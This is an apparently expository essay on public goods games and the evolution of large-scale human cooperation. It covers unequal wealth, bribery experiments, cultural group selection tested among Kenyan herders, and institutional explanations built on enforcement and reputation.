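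The estimated effect of moral messages has changed with more evidence. In 2019, with just over 40 trials, Antinyan and Asatryan found that such messages were ineffective on average. Even the newer result measures only the effect of letters. Antinyan and Asatryan suggest that tax morale could be important but deeply rooted, in which case a government that wanted to raise it would have to provide better public services or make sure that others pay too.

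The game still describes some tax decisions, such as whether to declare cash earnings. It can also explain why selfish people might want taxes to be compulsory. In the game with four players and 20 tokens each, all four would vote for a rule forcing everyone to contribute everything, because each would then earn 32 instead of 20.

### Players who don't have the same money

Those four players agree because they are identical. Suppose instead that one has 100 tokens and the other three have 10 each, with *m* still at 0.4. The table compares rules that differ in how much the rich player contributes, while the three poorer players always contribute everything.

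| Rule | Rich player's earnings | Each poorer player's earnings | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 100 | 10 | 130 |
| Rich player gives 0 | 112 | 12 | 148 |
| Rich player gives 10 | 106 | 16 | 154 |
| Rich player gives 20 | 100 | 20 | 160 |
| Rich player gives 100 | 52 | 52 | 208 |

Full contribution produces the largest total, but it leaves the rich player 48 tokens worse off than having no fund. The poorer players would win a majority vote for full contribution. A rich player with a veto would accept a contribution of at most 20, and one who could write the rules would pay nothing, although the others would still be slightly better off than without the fund. The players disagree about what the rule should be, which is a different problem from free riding because everybody could obey whichever rule they adopt.

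People also disagree about which goods are worth having. A new runway may benefit frequent flyers but harm people who live under the flight path. The game can represent this by giving each player a different *m*, which may be negative. But someone who refuses to pay for the runway might then be either a free rider or an opponent, and making opponents pay is not the same as making free riders pay. Experimenters avoid this problem by paying the benefits in money, which everyone wants.

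Meloni, Xia and Moreno (2017) argue in *Heterogeneous resource allocation can change social hierarchy in public goods games* that the standard game can't reproduce the unequal distribution of wealth in real economies. A common rule of thumb is that 20% of the population accounts for 80% of the wealth. In the standard network version, where contributors divide their money evenly among several games, it takes almost 70% of the games to produce 80% of the earnings.

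Meloni and colleagues simulated 10,000 players who shifted money towards the games that had paid them best in the previous round. When players responded strongly to past earnings, most put nearly everything into a single game, and about 20% of the games produced 80% of the earnings. Cooperation also survived at a lower multiplier than when players divided their money evenly.

The simulation shows that a small change to the game can produce large inequalities, but it is weak evidence about how people become rich. It ranks games by how much they produce and does not rank people by wealth. Every player also has the same amount to invest in each round, so nobody builds up or inherits a fortune.

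Meloni and colleagues also found that a contributor who gives very little can make the rest of a group worse off. If four people give 10 tokens each and the multiplier is 2, each receives 20. If a fifth person joins and gives 2, the fund grows to 84, but each person's share falls to 16.8. This happens only because the multiplier stays fixed as the group grows. If *m* stayed fixed instead, the fifth person's 2 tokens would benefit everyone.

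### Who writes the rules

In a public goods game, the experimenter decides how productive the fund is, how players share it and who can punish, whereas people in a society argue over these things. Powers and colleagues therefore distinguish a political interaction, in which people settle the rules, from an economic interaction, in which they act under those rules.

People can use politics to get rid of a public goods problem altogether. When the Ache of Paraguay took up farming, they voted in local meetings to transfer fields from public to private ownership. A family that neglected its own field would then bear the loss itself. A model that treats the sharing rule as fixed can't represent this decision.

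The people who make the rules may not represent everyone who lives under them. Powers and colleagues give the example of ancient Egypt, whose rulers biased the rules in their own favour, and expect rules to be more efficient where people's interests coincide or their bargaining power is roughly equal. In the example with one rich player, the players' interests conflict, so the outcome depends on who makes the rules.

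Some experiments add a political stage by letting participants vote on punishment or choose between communities, but the experimenters wrote the options, and participants usually had an equal say. The game would be closer to many real political conflicts if a player could use wealth to influence the vote, or could stop the others from voting again.

### Membership of many groups

A person may belong to a family, a firm, a church and a residents' association, and has to divide time and money among them. In *An Institutional Mechanism for Assortment in an Ecology of Games*, Smaldino and Lubell (2011) simulate people who play several public goods games at once and can join or leave them. Some always contribute, dividing their resources evenly among their games, and the others never do.

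When games had no size limit, everyone ended up in all the surviving games, and free riders earned much more than contributors. Limiting how many games each person could join helped contributors only slightly. A low limit on the number of people in each game let contributors earn more than free riders.

This works because contributors leave games that don't repay what they put in, while free riders stay until there is nobody left to exploit. Contributors who find a good group stay in it, and once the group is full, no more free riders can enter. Some free riders end up grouped only with each other and earn nothing. The limit on group size thus produces assortment without anyone punishing others or tracking reputations.

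Smaldino and Lubell infer that political processes open to everyone are less likely to produce cooperation. Their model does show a trade-off between openness and cooperation, but only for groups that can turn people away. A residents' association can limit its membership but can't stop non-members from breathing the cleaner air it campaigned for. The simulated people also never change their behaviour, so the results show who earns more, not whether contributing would spread.

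Cooperation in one group can also harm another, which is how Muthukrishna describes corruption. An official who gives a contract to his daughter helps his family but harms the state, and a manager who hires a friend helps the friend but harms better applicants. Bribery is cooperation between two people. In a basic public goods game, anyone who withholds a token keeps it, so players can't cheat the group to help someone else in it.

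### A leader who takes bribes

Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, added bribery to a public goods game played in Canada. In each round, one player was picked at random as leader and could use taxes taken from the group to punish the others. In the bribery version, players could also offer the leader points. For each player, the leader then accepted the offer, punished the player or did nothing. The instructions used neutral language.

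A selfish leader has reason to prefer bribes, because a token in the common fund returns only *m* to the leader, while a token paid as a bribe is worth a full token. With *m* at 0.4 and four other players, a leader who makes each of them contribute 5 tokens gets 8, but one who makes each of them pay a bribe of 5 gets 20. Bribes are easier to collect when the leader can do more harm to people who refuse.

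When bribery was possible, average contributions fell by 25%, or 1.4 points out of an endowment of 10. Leaders with greater power to punish had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. When the fund's multiplier was low, stronger leaders raised contributions if they couldn't take bribes but lowered them if they could.

The researchers then tried to reduce corruption by showing players how much the leader had contributed, or everything the leader had done. These measures raised contributions when leaders were strong or the multiplier was high, but not to the level of games without bribery. With weak leaders and a low multiplier, revealing everything had no effect on contributions, and revealing only the leader's contribution lowered them. Muthukrishna suggests that transparency can backfire by showing people that bribery is normal and how much to pay.

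Participants' backgrounds also made some difference. People who had grown up in more corrupt countries were slightly more likely to accept bribes, while those whose families came from such countries were less likely to. The researchers suspect that some Canadian-born participants were reacting against a stereotype. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) reports a different bribery game in nine countries, where participants' norms about taking bribes correlated with an index of how corrupt people perceive each country to be. A correlation across nine countries can't establish a cause, but it suggests that attitudes in such games are somewhat related to corruption outside them.

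The experiment also left no room for leaders to build a reputation for honesty or for players to vote a corrupt leader out, because a new leader took over each round. Leaders also could not accept a bribe and then punish the person who paid it. *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023) varies whether the rules protect high contributors from punishment. Without this protection, an official can demand money from people who have already paid their share.

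### Extending the game or replacing it

Muthukrishna defends the public goods game as a way to isolate the core of a problem before studying it in a messy society. He accepts that such models can leave out relevant factors, and his own research on bribery adds one of them.

This defence works better for some omissions than for others. One test is whether a model that adds the omitted feature reduces to the linear game when that feature is removed. If so, the new model extends the game; otherwise, the two models describe different problems.

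| Feature of modern life | Change needed | Does removing it restore the linear game? |
|---|---|---|
| Tax enforcement | A chance of detection and a fine | Yes |
| Unequal wealth | Different endowments | Yes |
| Disagreement about goods | A different *m* for each player | Yes |
| Conflict over rules | An earlier stage in which players choose the rules | Yes, if the rules they can choose include the standard ones |
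| Membership of many groups | Several funds at once | Yes |
| Bribery | A leader who can punish and take payments | Yes |
| Trade in private goods | Goods that sellers can withhold, partners who can refuse, hidden quality | No |
| Division of labour along a chain | Different jobs done in order, all of them essential | No |

Passing this test doesn't mean that results from the basic game still hold after the extension. Stronger leaders helped poor groups cooperate when leaders couldn't take bribes, but allowing bribery reversed that result. Studying one problem in isolation is safe when the missing features only make an effect larger or smaller, but it can mislead when they change the effect's direction. Researchers can't know which will happen without adding the feature and testing it.

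An extended version of the game can also predict behavior correctly even when the original dilemma explains little of it. For example, adding near-certain detection to the linear game correctly predicts that Danish employees will pay tax on their wages. But the prediction would be the same if the government spent all the money on palaces, because the employees can't avoid paying either way. Whether the tax funds a public good matters more to how people vote and whether they declare income that nobody else reports.

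## Two explanations of how cooperation survived the growth of societies

The main reasons to contribute to a group weaken as it grows. Powers and Lehmann list these reasons as the contributor's own share of the result, help in return from people who noticed the contribution, and benefits to relatives. Yet over the past 12,000 years small communities grew into states of millions, and people kept building canals, walls and roads together.

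Powers and colleagues think this is too short a time for genetic evolution to have changed much about how people make decisions, and they compare two other explanations. One is cultural group selection, the theory that people learn from those around them to follow norms that go against their own interests, and that groups with more cooperative norms outcompete the rest. The other is that people changed the rules they lived under so that cooperating was still in their own interests.

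The growth of states may be only part of what needs explaining. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of a book by Robert Boyd, reports his view that large-scale cooperation with non-relatives has been very common throughout human history, including among foragers.

### Competition between groups with different norms

Boyd and Richerson developed the theory of cultural group selection from the 1980s onwards. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, they emphasise two processes that maintain a norm within a group: people adopt the most common behaviour, and they punish those who deviate from it.

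Sanctions can sustain useless customs as well as useful ones, so neither process favours cooperation in particular. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2021), in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation*, point out that groups in the same environment can therefore settle on different norms. Some communities cooperate only in war and fishing, while others just downstream do so only in house building and rituals. Kinship and simple reciprocity don't easily explain such differences.

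Henrich and Muthukrishna describe three processes that could select among norms. Powerful people may push for norms that suit them. Shocks such as floods and epidemics tend to leave the most stable norms in place. Competition between groups favours norms that benefit the group, and Henrich and Muthukrishna rely on this third process to explain cooperation. Competition includes war, but *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* adds that groups can also compete peacefully, by attracting more migrants or imitators.

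*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) illustrates the theory with two norms about livestock. One forbids stealing from anyone who follows the same norm, and the other only forbids stealing from relatives. People under the second norm lose more animals to each other, so the theory predicts that their population will shrink, or that they will leave or adopt the customs of neighbouring groups. A member can't get the benefits of the first norm by following it alone, because the rest of the group would go on stealing.

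### A test among Kenyan herders

If competition between culturally distinct groups shaped norms of cooperation, those norms should favour people who are culturally similar. Handley and Mathew tested this with 759 people from nine clans of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. These four peoples of northern Kenya compete for pasture and water, and sometimes raid one another's cattle.

Participants agreed or disagreed with 49 statements about how people should behave. For each statement, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in answers that lay between two groups and not within them. This measure is called cultural F<sub>ST</sub>. For two groups of equal size, it is

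F<sub>ST</sub> = variance between the groups / (*q*(1 − *q*))

where *q* is the overall share who agree. If 80% of one group and 40% of the other agree, *q* is 0.6 and F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.04/0.24, or 0.17.

Averaged over all the statements, F<sub>ST</sub> ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 between peoples and was below 0.06 between clans of the same people. Genetic differences between neighbouring peoples are usually much smaller. Among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in Congo, the largest genetic F<sub>ST</sub> was 0.002. In large groups, F<sub>ST</sub> is roughly equal to relatedness. By Hamilton's rule, competition between groups could therefore favour a behaviour that gives others more than five times what the individual loses if F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.2, but others would have to gain more than 500 times as much as the individual loses if it is 0.002.

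Participants also judged 16 stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger from the same clan, another clan or another people. As cultural F<sub>ST</sub> rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would endorse cooperating fell by nearly half. Geographic distance had no significant effect. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best. Handley and Mathew take this as a further sign that competition was responsible.

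The results fit the theory, but the design makes it hard to separate cultural distance from ethnic loyalty. Handley and Mathew used the average cultural distance over all six pairs of peoples for everyone who judged stories about an unspecified neighbouring people. The analysis therefore mostly compares attitudes to one's own clan, other clans and other peoples, and there are many reasons besides cultural similarity to favour one's own people. Cultural and geographic distance were also closely correlated (0.93), so their effects are hard to tell apart.

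The one comparison involving a named foreign people went against the prediction. Rendille participants more often endorsed cooperating with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although that clan was culturally closer. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille need the Samburu as friends because they are few and militarily weak, and that Rendille elders may have agreed on this norm. This explanation is close to the institutional account.

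Cooperation might also cause cultural similarity. In *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization*, De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023) argue that people develop shared customs by repeatedly helping each other.

Handley and Mathew use raiding to challenge explanations based only on what happens within groups. In one Turkana area, raids cause about half of all deaths among adult men, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet the prevailing norms encourage raids on other peoples while deterring them among nearly a million Turkana. If people simply adopted rules that benefited them, it is puzzling that they don't stop raiding altogether. But self-interested people could want peace and still fail to get it, because peace between two peoples is itself a dilemma and neither side has an authority that could enforce a treaty on both.

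### Making rules as a game

Powers and colleagues assume that people mostly pursue their own interests when they deal with non-relatives. They treat rule-making as a political game that people play before the economic game that the rules govern. A selfish player will support a rule if it lets that player earn more in the economic game.

The four players with 20 tokens each, who would all vote to make contributing compulsory, could together pay an inspector 8 tokens to enforce the rule. A free rider gains 12 tokens by not contributing, but the inspector catches free riders three times out of four and fines them 20 tokens, so they lose 15 on average, more than they gain. After paying the inspector, each player earns 30 tokens, compared with 20 without the rule.

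The same rule can work in a much larger group. With a thousand players and the multiplier still at 1.6, a free rider gains almost 20 tokens, so the fine has to rise to about 27. Everyone is still better off as long as inspection costs less than 12 tokens per player.

People made rules long before there were states. Among the !Kung of southern Africa, the owner of the first arrow to pierce an animal decides how to share the meat. Powers and colleagues also note that the Kapauku of New Guinea had about 120 rules, while 40,000 new laws took effect in the United States in 2014. This compares one society's total with another's additions in a single year, and it doesn't show that the extra laws sustain cooperation.

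Lehmann and colleagues develop the account by comparing five types of society, from mobile foragers to liberal democracies. They argue that all complex societies use four "levers" to keep reciprocity working.

| Lever | How it supports cooperation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nested groups | People have fewer others to keep track of, and whole groups can deal with each other | Teams within a company |
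| Local enforcement | People who know what happened can respond to it | Villages that police their own commons |
| Central enforcement | A free rider faces one powerful opponent | A state that can jail tax evaders |
| Rules | People know what to expect of each other | Written laws |

Lehmann and colleagues predict that larger societies will have more levels of nested groups and depend more on central power. They say that a large market society that cooperated efficiently without any central coercion would refute their view. So far, the main evidence is that their account fits histories already known when they wrote it. And since repeated games have so many equilibria, showing that reciprocity could have sustained a society doesn't show that it did.

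### Who pays for the institution

Somebody has to pay the inspector and make sure the inspector doesn't take bribes, which brings back the problem of second-order free riders. In some models of cultural group selection, enforcers never recover what they lose by enforcing, but their groups outlast groups without enforcers. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) offers a solution that doesn't need competition between groups.

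Some cooperation dilemmas are easier to solve than others. In rural Japan, villagers who shared a forest were tempted to take too much from it, and it was hard to see who did. Villages therefore hired "detectives" to catch and fine offenders. The detectives could have abused their position, but people watched them closely and they had a reputation to lose. Concern for reputation kept these few conspicuous officials honest, even though it was too weak to protect the forest directly.

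In the model, people sometimes have a chance to repay a stranger's trust and sometimes a chance to contribute to an institution. Strangers may see what a person did in the previous round and decide whether to trust them. With one set of the model's values, the argument runs as follows:

1. Repaying trust costs 0.5, and strangers see it only a quarter of the time. Being trusted is worth 2, and the opportunity arises in half of all rounds. The expected gain from a good reputation is therefore at most 0.25 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.25. Nobody repays trust, however patient they are.
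2. Contributing to the institution costs a third as much, about 0.17, and strangers see it three quarters of the time. The expected gain is now 0.75, so even fairly impatient people contribute.
3. The institution turns each unit it receives into three units of incentives, half spent on fining cheats and half on monitoring. If nearly everyone contributes, the fine is 0.25 and strangers see three quarters of what people do. Cheating now saves only 0.25, while the expected gain from a good reputation is about 0.66. Anyone who values the next round at least 40% as much as the present one will repay trust, or 45% if strangers also trust people with no record.

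Strangers must also have good reason to trust contributors, so enough contributors must repay trust as well. An institution that produces only a third of a unit of incentives for each unit it receives makes hardly any difference. An institution also wastes a little money where nearly everyone would have cooperated without it.

The result depends on the assumption that contributing to the institution requires less sacrifice and is easier to observe than the behaviour the institution enforces. This is plausible for a village detective, but less so for a tax official who takes bribes in private. The model also doesn't allow anyone to divert the institution's fines and rewards for personal gain, and it doesn't explain how people set up the institution. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* models a later step, in which reliance on a public body that judges reputations can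 spread as people copy each other, depending on the body's size and how much bad behaviour it tolerates.

Lie-Panis and colleagues cite evidence from 23 societies that institutions work better where people are more honest when nobody is enforcing the rules. The political scientist Robert Putnam found that Italy's regional governments performed best where people tended to join sports clubs and choral societies. Both findings fit the model, but good government might also make people more honest and more willing to join clubs.

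People can sometimes enforce rules without sacrificing anything. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a Fijian village where a family broke the rules by working on Sundays. Someone stole their cooking pots and crops while they were away, and someone burned one of their fields at night. Villagers generally believe that such attackers are jealous rivals, and would normally have hunted them down, but they let these attacks pass because the family was in bad standing. The thieves punished the family and kept the pots, so the village didn't need anyone to sacrifice anything for the common good.

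### What conformity can do

Imitation could explain why people make such sacrifices. If they copy the majority even when it costs them money, a norm of contributing can last without making contributors better off. But conformity also preserves free riding. If only 10% of a group contribute, copying the majority pushes those few to stop. According to Powers and colleagues, models that compare conformity with copying high earners, all else being equal, have generally failed to show that conformity helps cooperation spread. Copying prestigious people helps cooperation spread more than conformity does.

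Conformity may still help cultural group selection by keeping groups distinct. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* points out that migrants break down these differences unless they adopt local customs. But *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* describes a model by Morgan and Thompson in which conformity preserves differences only if it is strong or if people have no other biases about what to copy. Neither condition seems likely.

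Experimental evidence is mixed on how far people follow norms at their own expense. Henrich and Muthukrishna report a study in eight societies in which 833 children chose either two rewards for themselves or one for themselves and one for an anonymous partner. They first watched a video of a local adult who called the equal choice good, called the selfish choice good or approved of both. In all eight societies, children were more likely to make the choice the adult had praised. Powers and colleagues cite other experiments in which adults often didn't conform, especially when conforming would have lowered their earnings. They also rely on the evidence that players learn to give less in public goods games, although well-informed players still give something.

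People may also find it satisfying to follow a norm. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* models people who weigh this satisfaction against material gain, with the weight varying from person to person. Such people could accept some material loss to contribute, even when no rule makes contributing profitable.

### Why harmful rules last

Both accounts must explain why societies keep rules that hurt them. Under the institutional account, harmful rules last because they benefit the people with the power to make them. Lehmann and colleagues add that when people give leaders more power to solve the group's problems, the leaders can use that power to benefit themselves and leave the group worse off.

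Some customs are harder to explain this way because it isn't clear that anyone gains much from them. Henrich and Muthukrishna mention foot-binding, female genital cutting and eating dead relatives, which spread a fatal brain disease. They attribute these customs to the same sanctions that sustain cooperation. Competition between groups should eventually remove harmful customs, but it may be slow, and some customs may harm the group as a whole too little to affect whether it survives.

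Advocates of cultural group selection also cite harmful customs as evidence that sanctions can stabilise any behaviour, and argue that competition between groups is therefore needed to explain why so many norms are cooperative. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this conclusion premature. Boyd and Richerson had found a stable outcome with a good deal of cooperation in a model where people punished only free riders. Punishment could stabilise any behaviour only in another model, where people also punished contributors who didn't punish. The paper questions whether real people do this.

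### Competition among rules that already work

The two accounts conflict only if cultural group selection requires people to act against their own interests. In a weaker version of the theory, each group's norms already pay the individuals who follow them, and competition between groups determines which norms spread. Suppose people earn 30 tokens in groups that have the inspector from the earlier example and 20 in groups that have no rule. Nobody in either kind of group could earn more by changing their behaviour alone, so nobody is acting against their own interests. If each population grew in proportion to its earnings, the groups with inspectors would go from a tenth of all people to more than half in six generations.

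Each explanation fills a gap in the other. Models of cultural group selection usually don't explain how a group arrived at its rules, which the institutional account can explain through politics. People may still choose bad rules, because they misjudge the effects or have conflicting interests, but competition between groups can favour those that happened to choose well. Powers and colleagues noted in 2021 that there were essentially no models of this kind of selection among rules.

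Lehmann and colleagues argue that if cooperation depends on competition between groups, cooperation across the whole planet would require competition with other planets, whereas reciprocity has no such limit. This objection seems too strong when applied to the weaker version of the group-competition account, because competition between countries could favour cooperation among them. Countries that keep their agreements, for example, might attract more trade and allies than countries that don't.

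Powers and colleagues recommend separating the accounts by finding out whether people who monitor and punish others gain or lose by it. Net losses would suggest that people follow norms at their own expense, as the strong version of cultural group selection requires. Net gains, like those of the Fijian thieves and the Trentino guards who kept a third of each fine, would favour the institutional account. But gains would also be compatible with the weaker version of cultural group selection, so distinguishing it from a purely institutional explanation requires evidence about how rules spread. Records of when communities adopted a rule could show whether their members worked it out themselves, copied it from a richer neighbour or had it imposed by a conqueror.

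Handley and Mathew cite a study in which stronger competition between firms increased cooperation within them. This is direct evidence that competition matters, but managers may have responded to the competition by changing their firms' rules.
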